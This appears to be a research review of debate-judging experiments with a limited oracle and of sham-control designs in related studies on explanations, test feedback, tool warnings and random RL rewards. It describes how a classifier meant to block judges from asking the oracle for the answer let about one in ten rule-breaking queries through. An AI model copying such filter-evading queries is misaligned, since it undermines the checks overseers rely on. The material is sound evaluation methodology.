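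For its next phase, the team generated new debates in which neither side saw the other's opening. Two queries raised error by 3.9 points in those debates, close to the earlier 3.4, so the flaw probably did not cause the harm from real queries. The new debates provide less evidence about the placebo, because the team has published no placebo figure for them.

### Progress updates as evidence

Nearly everything known about the re-judging comes from Maiorino's progress updates to the project's funders and followers. These updates are short, describe the team's own work, and have not been peer reviewed. They link to a protocol and several reports, but Maiorino writes in the last update that the final report, code and data are not yet public.

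The updates are more believable because the team published the bugs, withdrew its own explanation and reported that its main rule had not passed, none of which makes the project look successful. The team had also committed in advance to publishing a negative result if it got one.

A short update can miss important errors. After the next phase, the team believed that its judges had seen each debate with the correct answer in both positions. A later check showed that nobody had implemented this control, and the team withdrew its claim to a fully pre-registered, mirrored result, although the main finding held up in a reanalysis. Outside readers need the files to catch such mistakes. One reader, with help from AI assistants, examined the scripts and stored results behind that reanalysis and worked out how far the missing control could have shifted the estimate. Nobody has done a comparable public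 check of the placebo result.

The placebo result has no reported replication within the project either. The team planned an "empty-evidence diagnostic" for the new debates, but the updates give no result for it. The final phase tested seven judges, most of them much stronger than the pilot's, under six conditions: four query budgets, the document with the debate, and the document alone. On Manifund, Maiorino puts the harm from a single query in that phase at under one point. He treats that estimate as only suggestive, because about one in ten of the queries that reached the oracle broke or may have broken the experiment's rules. Because none of the six conditions was a placebo, the results can't show whether the exchange still accounts for half of the remaining harm.

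## Separating what the oracle says from how it is delivered

A placebo oracle keeps the exchange but removes the information. After re-judging the pilot's debates, Maiorino and Marcellino also tried the reverse by putting the judges' queries and the oracle's answers in a neutral table and giving it to a judge in a new session with no record of the original exchange. Maiorino reports on Manifund that this removed a large share of the harm.

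The judge reading the table had the same facts as the judge that had queried the oracle, including any mistakes by the oracle and any true but irrelevant support for the dishonest debater. If the content of those answers alone had misled judges, it should have misled the table's reader about as often. In the island debate, the table would have a single row containing the question about the ferry strike and the answer "yes". A judge that blames the strike after asking about it, but not after reading that row, is reacting to something other than the answer's content.

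The update gives no figure for the "large share", no interval, and no number of debates. It also doesn't specify which debates the team replayed. If the team replayed only debates in which the judge had reached the wrong verdict after querying, some verdicts would have been correct on a second run in any format, because some of the original mistakes were due to chance. Rerunning the debates in the conversation format as well as the table format would have controlled for this.

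### What the table adds to the placebo

Together, the placebo and the table fill most of the two-by-two design that crosses content with delivery. Each entry is the increase in judge error compared with having no oracle.

| | Empty replies | Real answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In turns | 1.6 points | 3.4 points |
| In a table | not reported | well below 3.4 points, no figure given |

Suppose an empty table does no harm and the effects of content and delivery add up. Moving the real answers into a table should then reduce the harm from 3.4 points to 1.8. The 1.6 points removed would be 47% of the harm, which might count as a large share.

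If the table instead removed 2.6 points, turns would do more harm with real answers than with empty ones, and the placebo would have understated the harm from the exchange by a point. The published results fit either case, and combining them this way is valid only if the replay and the placebo arm used comparable debates and judges.

Unlike a placebo, the table also suggests a remedy. A developer could let one copy of the judge ask the questions and have a second copy decide from the debate and the table, which would add one session per debate.

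### Why a table might do less harm

Maiorino names three possible causes of the part of the harm that the table removed: turn structure, conversational presentation and commitment to earlier questions. The replay changed all three at once. The original judge had written the questions itself and received the answers in separate messages, worded as conversational replies.

An experimenter could change these features one at a time. Each row below differs from the row above it in one respect.

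| Version | Separate turns | Conversational wording | Query appears as the judge's own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original exchange | yes | yes | yes |
| Same exchange, queries attributed to another judge | yes | yes | no |
| Same exchange pasted into one message | no | yes | no |
| Table in a fresh context | no | no | no |

The transcript has to state who wrote each query. A language model acting as judge has no record of the conversation except its text, so a query inserted into the judge's turn looks like one the judge wrote.

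The team has reported no such series, but researchers have run similar ones on ordinary conversations to follow up *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). That paper found that models scoring above 90% on fully specified tasks did much worse when users revealed the same tasks bit by bit. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got worse in much the same way, so extra reasoning did not solve the problem.

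*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compares five ways to deliver a question: whole, as a list of fragments in one message, one fragment per turn, one fragment per turn with a final turn that restates them all, and one fragment per turn with each turn repeating the earlier fragments. Because the list rewords the question but uses only one turn, it separates the effect of rewording from the effect of multiple turns. The fragments count as preserving the question only if the model's score on the list is at least 80% of its score on the original. A table of oracle answers needs a similar check because summarizing an answer could drop a qualification or make the answer clearer than it was.

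The best evidence for commitment comes from Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*. The model they studied most, Qwen3-8B, scored 90.2 on maths problems given in one prompt and 65.9 when the same information arrived over several turns. Lin and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier replies with neutral acknowledgements of the same length, leaving the user's messages and the order of turns unchanged. The model's predictions moved closer to those it made from the single prompt, so some of the discrepancy came from the model's own earlier text.

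*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models did worse on multi-turn maths problems when their past responses stayed in the context. But in real conversations, replacing past responses with a placeholder slightly lowered the quality of later answers, as rated by another model.

In these maths problems, a model often guesses at a solution before it has all the facts, and then sticks to the guess. A debate judge differs because it has read the whole debate before it makes a query, and a one-line question commits it to much less than a draft solution does. The two cases are more alike if the judge writes out its reasoning before each query, because that reasoning may already favour one side.

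Turns that add nothing can also lower accuracy. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), spreading a task over several turns lowered accuracy by an average of 36.3 points across eight models. Neutral clarification, which changed neither the task nor the correct answer, lowered it by another 4.4 points. Of these results, the one for neutral clarification is the closest to the placebo turns in the debate experiment.

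In that study, accuracy was also 8.1 points lower when the conversation raised a possible change to the task and then rejected it than when it never mentioned the change. Putting the same proposal and rejection into a single message lowered accuracy by 7.5 points compared with stating the task directly, so most of the loss seems to come from the extra text rather than from the turn structure. If the same applies to oracle exchanges, pasting the exchange into one message would help little, and a table would help mainly by leaving text out.

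Multi-turn conversation doesn't always increase errors. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) joined the earlier turns of a conversation into one long prompt and asked models to answer the last question again. The answers were more concise but more likely to contain errors, which suggests that the conversational format had made the models more cautious.

### Phase 2: new debates and a missing control

The team's next experiment, Phase 2, tested content and delivery together in one larger design. It used new debates in which neither side knew the other's opening statement. The debaters were Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.7-Plus, and Llama 3.3 70B also served as the oracle. The planned judges were four open models ranging from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The design included one arm with empty evidence and two full-document arms. The experiment produced 22,140 verdicts and cost $172.86.

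Error was 3.9 points higher with two queries than with none (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.7; *p* = 0.0006 after correcting for testing several hypotheses).

Many of the questions may have been poorly suited to an oracle. Before the run, the team used a program to sort the 106 questions by the pattern of the oracle's replies, apparently to show how far those replies could settle each question. The program labeled six questions "full", 41 "partial" and 59 "none". An AI-assisted audit checked the sorting, but the team dropped a planned human check. If the labels mean what they seem to, accurate answers had little chance of offsetting any harm from asking on more than half the questions.

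The protocol also required each judge to see every debate twice, with the correct answer in position A once and in position B once. The swap matters because language models often favour answers in a particular position. Nobody had implemented it, so the correct answer was in the same position both times. The team discovered this in August while preparing Phase 3 and published an erratum with a reanalysis. They chose the reanalysis method before calculating any results by position.

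The archived results cover 246 units, each a question paired with one of its debates and averaged over judges and debater models.

| Position of the correct answer | Units | Rise in error with two queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 128 | 1.44 points |
| B | 118 | 7.68 points |

We would see a gap this large if queries raised error by 4.56 points in general and also moved about 3.1% of verdicts towards the answer in position A. But the two rows contain different debates, and the verdicts in the second row may have been easier to change for some other reason. Only the missing swap could have shown which explanation is right.

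The reanalysis gives the two positions equal weight and estimates a rise of 4.56 points (2.89 to 6.25). An outside commenter who checked the script pointed out that this figure and the original 3.9 estimate different quantities, so 4.56 is not simply the original figure corrected for position. The original counts all 246 units equally. The reanalysis first averages the debates on each question that share a position, then gives the three fictional worlds equal weight, and finally averages the two positions.

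Weighting the positions equally makes little difference, because the original split of 128 to 118 was close to even. Applying that split to the two rises in the table gives 4.43 points. Equal weighting accounts for about 0.1 of the 0.6-point increase, and the rest comes from how the reanalysis weights questions and worlds.

The commenter also calculated how much the missing verdicts could matter. If swapping the answers would change the effect by the same amount in every debate, the mirrored result would lie between 2.1 and 5.9 points, so the harm would remain. The conclusion is less secure if the amount can vary between debates. If swapping changes the effect by 4.5 points in some debates, the lower end of the 95% interval could reach zero, and at 7.9 points the estimate itself could. These bounds are deliberately pessimistic, because the changes would have to line up almost perfectly with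 the positions the experiment happened to use.

### The content and packaging contrasts

Phase 2 should also have shown how much of the harm came from the oracle's answers and how much from their delivery. The erratum mentions an "evidence-content contrast", presumably between real and empty evidence, and a "packaging contrast", presumably between answers in turns and the same answers in a table. It describes the first contrast as stable under the reanalysis but, like the other updates, gives no size or direction for it, so readers can't tell whether real answers did more harm than empty ones in the new debates.

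The packaging result depends on how the team scored verdicts that its software could not read. The result was positive when the team counted these verdicts as errors and inconclusive when it excluded them. If "positive" means that judges did worse with turns than with a table, some of the apparent harm may have come from judges failing to give a verdict in the required format after a long exchange. A developer would still want to avoid those failures, perhaps by asking the judge to restate its verdict, but they would not be evidence that the exchange had made the judge reason badly.

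Phase 2 thus only weakly supports the July finding about the table. The updates also don't include error rates for the full-document arms, so it isn't clear how much the judges could have gained from having all the facts.

### Phase 3: one query, two judges

In Phase 3, the team reused the 492 new debates to measure how the harm varies with the number of queries. Only two of seven candidate judges passed the screening, Llama 3.3 70B and the far larger Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The team planned 9,840 verdicts with query budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. That is enough for two verdicts per combination of debate, budget and judge, presumably one for each position of the correct answer.

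One query raised error by 3.8 points on average (1.8 to 5.8).

| Judge | Rise in error with one query | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8 | 5.3 points | 2.5 to 8.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3 points | not reported, includes zero |

The larger judge did worse, though one would expect the opposite if oracle exchanges mainly hurt weak judges. But the 3.0-point gap between the judges is uncertain, with an interval of roughly −1 to 7 if their results were independent. The team had decided in advance not to draw conclusions about judge strength, and two models would be too few to support any.

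The updates don't report the results for 2, 4 and 8 queries, which would show whether the harm fades as judges get more answers, as it seemed to in the pilot. They also don't mention a placebo or table arm in Phase 3, so the 3.8 points could come from the answers, the exchange or both.

### The final run

For the last experiment, the team wrote new fictional worlds and used much stronger models. They had registered in advance a rule to stop if judges without queries were wrong on fewer than 10% of questions, which they judged too few errors for a peak at small query budgets to show up. A small trial triggered this rule. Two rounds of harder questions did not help, because the remaining errors came from ambiguous questions.

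They then changed the debate itself, giving the honest side to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the dishonest side to Claude Fable 5.1. Maiorino describes this as a disclosed continuation after a stop and does not claim that the original trial passed. The change didn't fully solve the problem, because judges in the main run still erred on only 4.34% of questions without queries.

The main run had 1,070 questions, each debated once. The same seven models judged every debate: Qwen3.8, three of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5) and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna). Opus 5.5 was also the oracle. The last column gives the number of wrong verdicts, calculated from the percentages by assuming that every judge returned a verdict on every question.

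| Condition | Judge error | Wrong verdicts out of 7,490 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate, no queries | 4.34% | 325 |
| Debate, one query | 5.11% | 383 |
| Debate, two queries | about 4.55% | 341 |
| Debate, six queries | 4.29% | 321 |
| Debate and document | 2.41% | 181 |
| Document alone | 0.59% | 44 |

One query raised error by 0.77 points (0.43 to 1.10), and six of the seven judges made more mistakes. The result passed the registered test (corrected *p* = 0.0002). Two queries raised error by 0.21 points, which was within the range expected by chance, and six queries left error almost unchanged.

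Haiku 4.5 had an error rate of 21% without queries, while the other judges' rates ranged from 0.2% to 2.9%. Haiku therefore made about 225 of the 325 mistakes in that condition. The update doesn't break down the 0.77-point rise with one query by judge, so Haiku may also account for much of it.

Adding the document to the debate lowered error by 1.9 points, so more facts could help the judges. Six queries to the oracle produced almost none of that improvement, even when the oracle was a strong model. The judges may have asked about the wrong claims, or the answers may have lowered error while the exchange itself raised it by about the same amount.

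### The faulty query filter

A judge could defeat the purpose of a limited oracle by asking it which answer is correct. The team banned such queries and put a classifier between the judge and the oracle to block them, but the classifier failed a check of how well its decisions matched the rule. Before calculating any results, the team audited 840 judge sessions and found that about one in ten of the queries the classifier let through broke the rule or might have broken it.

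A worst-case check, fixed in advance, showed that the one-query peak would disappear if bad queries had flipped the verdict in about 0.25% of sessions. If that share refers to the one-query condition, it is about 19 of 7,490 verdicts. If every judge had used its query, about 750 sessions would have contained a bad or doubtful query, and only one in 40 of those queries would have had to flip the verdict to remove the peak. Maiorino therefore calls the peak suggestive.

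The worst case assumes that bad queries led judges to wrong verdicts. Asking outright for the answer should usually help a judge, so these queries may have hidden harm more often than they caused it. Hidden harm is a particular concern with six queries. If each query independently had a 10% chance of breaking the rule, a judge that used all six would have a 47% chance of making at least one bad query. Leaked answers could then explain some of the apparent recovery.

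The 0.77-point rise can't be divided into a content effect and a judge-side effect. Maiorino says the run had six conditions, and his update gives results for six, all in the table above, so the run appears to have had no sham arm or table replay. This is an inference from a short update, and only the unpublished report could settle it.

A sham arm would have been affordable, since the main run cost $3,246, or about $540 per condition. With the same precision as the one-query arm, its margin of error would have been about a third of a point, barely small enough to detect a judge-side effect that made up half of the rise. A useful sham arm would therefore have needed repeated verdicts or more questions.

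### Why the estimate shrank

The measured harm fell from about seven points in the pilot to less than one in the final run.

| Experiment | Queries | Rise in error | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, reanalysed | a few | 7.2 points | 4.6 to 10.2 |
| Re-judging, bugs fixed | a few | 3.4 points | 1.3 to 5.9 |
| Phase 2, new debates | 2 | 3.9 points | 2.2 to 5.7 |
| Phase 3, same debates as Phase 2 | 1 | 3.8 points | 1.8 to 5.8 |
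| Final run, new worlds | 1 | 0.77 points | 0.43 to 1.10 |

Repairing the two bugs probably explains most of the first drop. The next three estimates are close together, but they are not independent replications because they all use the same three fictional worlds.

Maiorino attributes the last drop to the harm being small for strong judges and appearing mostly in weaker ones. That may be part of the explanation, but Qwen3.8's results suggest it isn't all of it. Qwen3.8's error rose by 5.3 points in Phase 3. In the final run, the seven judges' errors rose by an average of 0.77 points, or about 5.4 points in total. Qwen3.8 could have repeated its earlier rise only if the changes in the other six had almost cancelled out, which is unlikely because at least five of them made more mistakes. Qwen3.8 was therefore probably harmed much less in the final run, and a difference in judge strength can't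 explain that because it was the same model both times.

The worlds, the questions, the debaters and the query filter all changed between Phase 3 and the final run. The oracle also changed, from Llama 3.3 70B to Opus 5.5, which presumably gave fewer wrong answers. If the better answers explain the change in results, the content effect shrank while the harm from the exchange itself stayed about the same. If the new debates left judges with fewer close decisions, both effects would have shrunk. Running a sham oracle and a table replay with Qwen3.8 on both sets of debates would help distinguish these explanations.

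## Sham arms in other experiments on judges and verifiers

Researchers have also used sham arms to test explanations, evidence, feedback, warnings and training rewards. In the five experiments below, no judge queries an oracle, but the same difficulty arises because the aid both carries information and changes what the recipient reads or does.

| Real aid | Sham or comparison | What the comparison keeps |
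| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation of the forecast under review | Explanation of another week's forecast | Style, length and writer |
| Parts of an image chosen by debaters | Parts chosen at random | The number of parts, and true information |
| Record of which faulty programs each test caught | The same record with the catches reassigned | Number of rounds, length, overall progress |
| Warning attached to a suspect tool result | The same warning attached to a later result | Wording and a list of alternative tools |
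| Reward for correct answers in training | Reward at random | The problems and the training method |

### Explanations of the wrong forecast

Lukassen and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to judge how far off a forecast of a French household's weekly electricity use would be. The judge picked one of four error ranges, from under 5% to at least 30%, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. In all three arms, it saw the forecast, the data behind it, the forecasting program's usual error and a score for how much each input had moved the forecast. Two arms also included a plain-language explanation written by one of the same two models. In one arm it explained that week's forecast, and in the other it explained another week's.

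The experimenters made the placebo by shuffling the explanations of 60 forecasts so that no forecast kept its own. Both arms therefore contained the same texts, which matched the arms' length and style better than newly written filler could.

| | No explanation | Real explanation | Placebo explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, both judges | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| Accuracy, GPT-4o | 36.7% | 43.3% | 40.0% |
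| Accuracy, DeepSeek-R1 | 53.3% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Confidence, both judges | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
| Confidence, GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.09 |
| Confidence, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.71 |

None of the differences in accuracy between arms was statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues also calculated the probability that real and placebo explanations were equivalent, which they defined as a difference within about five percentage points. The probability was 43.1%, below the 95% they required, so it remains unclear whether the two are equivalent.

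They also conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, made the judges more confident. The evidence for this is weak. The rise in confidence was significant with real explanations (*p* = 0.002) and just short of significant with the placebo (*p* = 0.051), and the difference between the two was not significant either. These results are also averages across judges that responded differently. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose three times as much with real explanations as with placebo ones, while GPT-4o's rose only with the placebo.

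Another of their experiments seems to have repeated two of these arms with the same judges, forecasts and information. Accuracy there was 41.7% without an explanation and 39.2% with a real one, well below the 47.9% in the table. Much of the drop came from replies with no readable confidence rating, which rarely contained a valid answer and all counted as wrong. There were 38 of these among the 240 replies with an explanation and 13 among the 120 without. Among the remaining replies, accuracy was 46.5% with an explanation and 46.7% without. Formatting failures lowered accuracy by more than the difference between real and placebo explanations, much as unreadable verdicts made it harder to compare turns with tables in Phase 2 of the debate project.

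Explanations did the clearest harm in an experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, who corrupted the data behind some forecasts and asked judges which forecasts were unreliable. The judges caught 30% of the corrupted cases without an explanation and 15% with one. The researchers suggest that the explanations made the bad data sound sensible, which would be an effect of their content. Without a placebo arm, however, the experiment can't rule out that an explanation of some other forecast would have reassured the judges just as much.

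A judge with an oracle asks for information it can't see, but these judges received unrequested text that mostly restated figures they already had. A real explanation could add little, so a small content effect here is weak evidence about how much an oracle's answers can affect a judge. The placebo may also have been easier to detect than an empty oracle reply, because it described figures that didn't match the judge's own.

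### Randomly chosen evidence in image debates

When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, they tested it on images of handwritten digits. Two agents took turns revealing pixels to a judge, an image classifier that had learned to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% when they were chosen at random and 88.9% after a debate. This shows that the agents chose better evidence than chance would, but not that they needed to compete, since a single agent might have chosen equally good pixels.

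In 2026, experimenters added a single-agent arm to a similar test. They divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four. In consultancy, one agent named what the image showed and revealed the four cells that would best convince the judge. In debate, one agent named an answer and then took turns revealing cells with an opponent, which tried to lower the judge's score for that answer. The experimenters used three collections of images in two versions each, and varied how hard the agents searched for persuasive cells, from a random pick to the best available choice.

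When the judge was trained only on random cells, the consultant's accuracy fell by 3.1% to 22.8% across the six sets of images as it searched harder, because it found cells that exploited the judge's weaknesses. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly the same, and at full strength it beat consultancy by 4.8% to 22.9%.

A consultant that doesn't search for persuasive cells amounts to an ensemble, which pools the judge's opinions over many random selections. Even at its best setting, debate beat this ensemble by at most 2.9%, but it beat the full-strength consultant by much more. Most of debate's advantage over that consultant therefore came from avoiding the damage caused by the consultant's search. The experimenters likewise concluded that the opponent mainly kept the first agent from exploiting the judge.

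They then trained new judges on the debates and added a control that comes closer to a sham. Some judges saw which agent had revealed each cell and when, while control judges saw the selected cells with that information scrambled. The table gives results for handwritten digits when the opponent only criticises and doesn't propose its own answer.

| | Judge's accuracy, sources shown | Judge's accuracy, sources scrambled | Agent's answer correct, sources shown | Agent's answer correct, sources scrambled |
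| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two turns | 92.3% | 87.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Four turns | 85.2% | 73.7% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

Scrambling the sources lowered the judge's accuracy by 5.3 and 11.5 points. It had little effect on how often the first agent gave the correct answer, which the experimenters consider the more important measure. They repeated the comparison under two other sets of rules, and in four of the six cases the agent was right more often with the sources scrambled. Knowing who revealed what helped the judge interpret the cells, but there is no sign that it made the agent more truthful. The experimenters call this only a partial control. A judge trained on consultancy scored 95.8% on the same digits, higher than every debate judge in the table.

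Each random cell shows a true part of the image, so random cells are not a placebo. A judge shown four of them identified 60.6% of digits, compared with about 10% expected from guessing. Comparing random cells with chosen cells therefore measures the value of choosing evidence well, while a sham oracle measures the value of having evidence at all. An oracle experiment with a sham arm could measure both by also giving some judges true answers to randomly chosen questions. If those judges did as well as judges who wrote their own queries, the facts would be useful but the judges' choice of questions would add nothing. In the image debates, the agents chose the evidence, so the judge's skill at asking questions played no part.

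### Test results credited to the wrong tests

Liang and colleagues studied models that write tests to expose faulty solutions to programming problems. In the real-feedback arm, the model wrote tests in three rounds and received feedback after each round on which of a set of faulty solutions each test had caught. The placebo arm kept the prompt, the number of rounds and the length of the record the same, but reassigned the catches at random. In a third arm, the model wrote several batches of tests from scratch with no feedback.

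The score was the share of other faulty solutions that the tests exposed, after the researchers had removed tests on which accepted solutions disagreed.

| Problems | Model | No feedback | Placebo | Real | Real minus placebo, points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 114 | Qwen2.5 | 23.6% | 17.4% | 17.5% | +0.13 (−1.56 to 1.80) |
| 114 | Qwen3.5 | 21.2% | 24.4% | 23.9% | −0.50 (−2.13 to 1.08) |
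| 138 | Qwen2.5 | 42.4% | 31.0% | 33.0% | +1.99 (0.08 to 3.88) |
| 138 | Qwen3.5 | 49.9% | 54.4% | 54.7% | +0.28 (−1.41 to 2.03) |

The placebo lowered Qwen2.5's score and raised Qwen3.5's, in each case by nearly as much as the real feedback did. Without the placebo arm, the results would have seemed to show that feedback hurts Qwen2.5 and helps Qwen3.5. The format probably caused part of Qwen2.5's drop. In the later placebo rounds on the 114 problems, the software could read only about a quarter of Qwen2.5's output, compared with about 80% of Qwen3.5's.

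It is still unclear whether knowing which test caught which fault helps. For the 138 problems, Liang and colleagues decided before seeing any model output that a difference of less than two points would not matter. Qwen3.5's interval missed that standard for equivalence by 0.03 points. Qwen2.5 had an advantage of 1.99 points, and its interval excludes zero but falls far short of showing an advantage of two points. When the researchers compared equal numbers of usable tests, that advantage became a deficit of 0.30 points. They made this adjustment after the results were in, but it suggests that the advantage was fragile.

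The researchers also changed the design during the study. They added the placebo for the 114 problems after seeing how real feedback had performed. For the second set, they first required 20 faulty solutions per problem, but too few problems qualified, so they lowered the requirement to 18. They disclose both changes and don't present the results as confirmatory.

Their separate check on the verifier may matter more for oracle experiments. Test writers often run a new test on one accepted solution and treat its output as correct. Judged this way, a different method that automatically altered existing tests seemed to raise scores on the 114 problems by 11.6 points for one model and 12.6 for the other. When the researchers also required other accepted solutions to agree, the gains shrank to 2.1 and 2.2 points. Two doctoral students then reviewed a sample of 300 rejected inputs from this and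 an earlier set of problems. From their judgments, Liang and colleagues estimate that about 94% of the rejected inputs broke the rules of the problem. As with the faulty oracle in the debate pilot, the errors were in the verifier's answers, and a placebo could not have revealed them.

A model writing tests receives feedback without asking and uses it to try again, whereas a judge asks a question and gives a verdict. The reassigned record still showed overall progress, so even a difference of zero would not mean that feedback was useless.

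### Warnings at the wrong moment

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tested warnings about software tool failures that an AI agent might miss. An agent can detect that a tool has stopped responding, but it may miss an error in a normally formatted result, such as a negative price from a shopping tool. Their monitor compares each result with patterns learned from normal results. When a result breaks a pattern, the monitor adds a warning that describes the problem and lists other tools that could do the same job. Across four models and 80 tasks with deliberately corrupted results, the warnings raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%.

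To test whether timing mattered, they gave two DeepSeek models 57 new tasks and replaced the description of the problem with a general warning that the result might be unreliable. One arm attached this warning to the suspect result. The placebo arm held it back until the next result that looked normal. Another arm attached a warning to every result.

The table combines both models, so each arm has 114 attempts. The second run used the same 57 tasks.

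| Arm | Tasks completed, first run | Tasks completed, second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 26 | 29 |
| Warning at the suspect result | 33 | not run |
| Warning at the wrong moment | 32 | not run |
| Warning at every result | 46 | 43 |
| Warning at every result, no tool list | not run | 30 |

The right moment outperformed the wrong one by one task, or 0.9 points (95% interval −4.4 to 6.1). Panthi and Abdelfattah caution that a comparison of this size could reliably detect only effects of about 18 points or more. That estimate comes from a simulation and looks pessimistic here, since the measured interval makes an advantage above about six points unlikely.

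The arm that warned at every result did best, 17.5 points above the arm with no warnings. After the first run, the researchers noticed that each warning also listed the other tools the agent could use, which none of the 270 tool descriptions did. An agent warned at every step therefore always had this list, even in the nine tasks where the monitor never detected a problem. The always-warn arm differed from the others in the number of warnings, which tasks received them, and access to useful information. Its lead can't be attributed to any one of these differences, so it doesn't show that agents need more warnings rather than better-timed ones.

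The second run separated the list from the warning. Without the list, constant warnings performed about as well as no warnings. Restoring the list added 11.4 points (2.6 to 20.2).

The placebo warning came at the wrong moment but still contained the list, so it delivered the useful part one step late. Its near tie with the timely warning therefore shows that a short delay did little harm, not that the warnings worked only as a placebo.

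It is still uncertain whether a warning without the list has any value. The second run attached such warnings to more than 1,000 results, and agents may learn to ignore a warning that appears every time. No arm gave this warning only when the monitor had found a problem.

The second run also shows why each batch needs its own baseline. One of the models completed 12 of the 57 tasks without warnings in the first run and 17 in the second. An experimenter who compared the new stripped arm with the old baseline could have mistaken that drift for an effect.

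Unlike a judge, an agent gets warnings without asking and can respond by trying another tool. But an oracle exchange can hide a similar leak. If the instructions for writing queries name the kinds of claim worth checking, they may help the judge regardless of the oracle's reply. The real and sham arms would both get that help, and an experimenter would count it as a benefit of the exchange.

### Random rewards in place of a verifier

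Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve a model's mathematics. The model attempts many problems, a program rewards each correct final answer, and training makes the rewarded kind of response more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the program with several alternatives, including one that gave rewards at random.

Shao and colleagues report the following gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

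| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random reward) | 21.4 |
| An answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards raised accuracy 74% as much as correct rewards did. Training this model with a real checker raised accuracy by 29 points, but only 7.7 of those points depended on the checker's answers being right. Without the random-reward arm, a developer would naturally have credited the checker with the whole gain.

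Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, also gained from most of the rewards, but the result did not extend to other model families. Llama 3.1 8B improved with informative rewards, but random ones did little for it or for OLMo2-7B and sometimes made them worse. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, the gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

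*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to a side effect of the training algorithm. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, makes those with above-average rewards more likely and makes the rest less likely. If the rewards are random, these changes should cancel out on average. But the algorithm also limits how much an update can change each word's probability, commonly to within 20% of its old value.

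That limit affects common and rare words differently. For a word that the model chooses 90% of the time, the upper limit would be 108%, so the limit never stops its probability from rising, but it does stop it from falling below 72%. A word with a probability of 2% is limited in both directions, at 2.4% and 1.6%. Over many updates, this can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Shao and colleagues found one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math, working through problems in the style of computer code, which tended to help it solve them.

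Other researchers suspect that the test problems were in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that widely used tests are unreliable for Qwen2.5 for this reason. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If the model already knew many of the answers, training with random rewards may have made it better at recalling them without improving its reasoning.

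The starting scores are also in dispute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in *Spurious Rewards* and other papers with official and standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least outperform the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt. If a paper underestimates the starting score, part of the reported gain may only reflect the model learning to present its answers properly, which random rewards could plausibly produce too.

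A third explanation in *Checking the Checkers* is that random rewards help strong models, whatever their family. On this account, the limit on updates has too small an effect to explain the gains, and some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says that training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. It also reports that its training problems do not overlap with the listed training sources of Qwen2.5-Math. This addresses one concern about contamination, but the model could still have seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, limits and models.

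A more recent paper, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), gives another reason why a reward without information can have an effect. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random text, which either stood alone or followed an instruction to solve a maths problem. After 500 training steps, accuracy differed sharply between the two conditions, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Although the rewards carried no information in either condition, the instruction did. It could prompt the model to do something useful, which some of the random updates could then reinforce.

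A reward changes the model itself over hundreds of updates, while an oracle's reply changes only the text a judge reads. A fresh context can remove the effects of an exchange, but it can't undo training. *TR-ICRL* (2026) is closer to the oracle case because Qwen2.5-7B read reward messages in its prompt between attempts, and nothing else changed. The real messages depended on whether an answer matched the majority of the model's own attempts. Spurious messages led to lower accuracy than real ones, but higher than no messages.

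The paper suggests this happened because, on a problem the model always gets wrong, a spurious message that its answer is wrong happens to be true. The same could happen with a sham oracle if the judge errs in most debates of a certain kind.

### Why a sham affects some models and not others

A sham contains no information about which answer is right, so any effect it has must come from behaviour the model already has. In an invented example, two models each solve problems in one of two ways, and both use their preferred method 65% of the time. Training with random rewards then raises that share to 95%.

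| | Accuracy of preferred method | Accuracy of other method | Overall before | Overall after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 49.5% | 58.5% |
| Model B | 30% | 60% | 40.5% | 31.5% |

The same sham raises model A's accuracy by nine points and lowers model B's by nine. A model whose two methods were equally accurate would show no change in accuracy, even if its behaviour changed just as much. A model that already used its preferred method almost every time would also show little change, because its use of that method could hardly increase.

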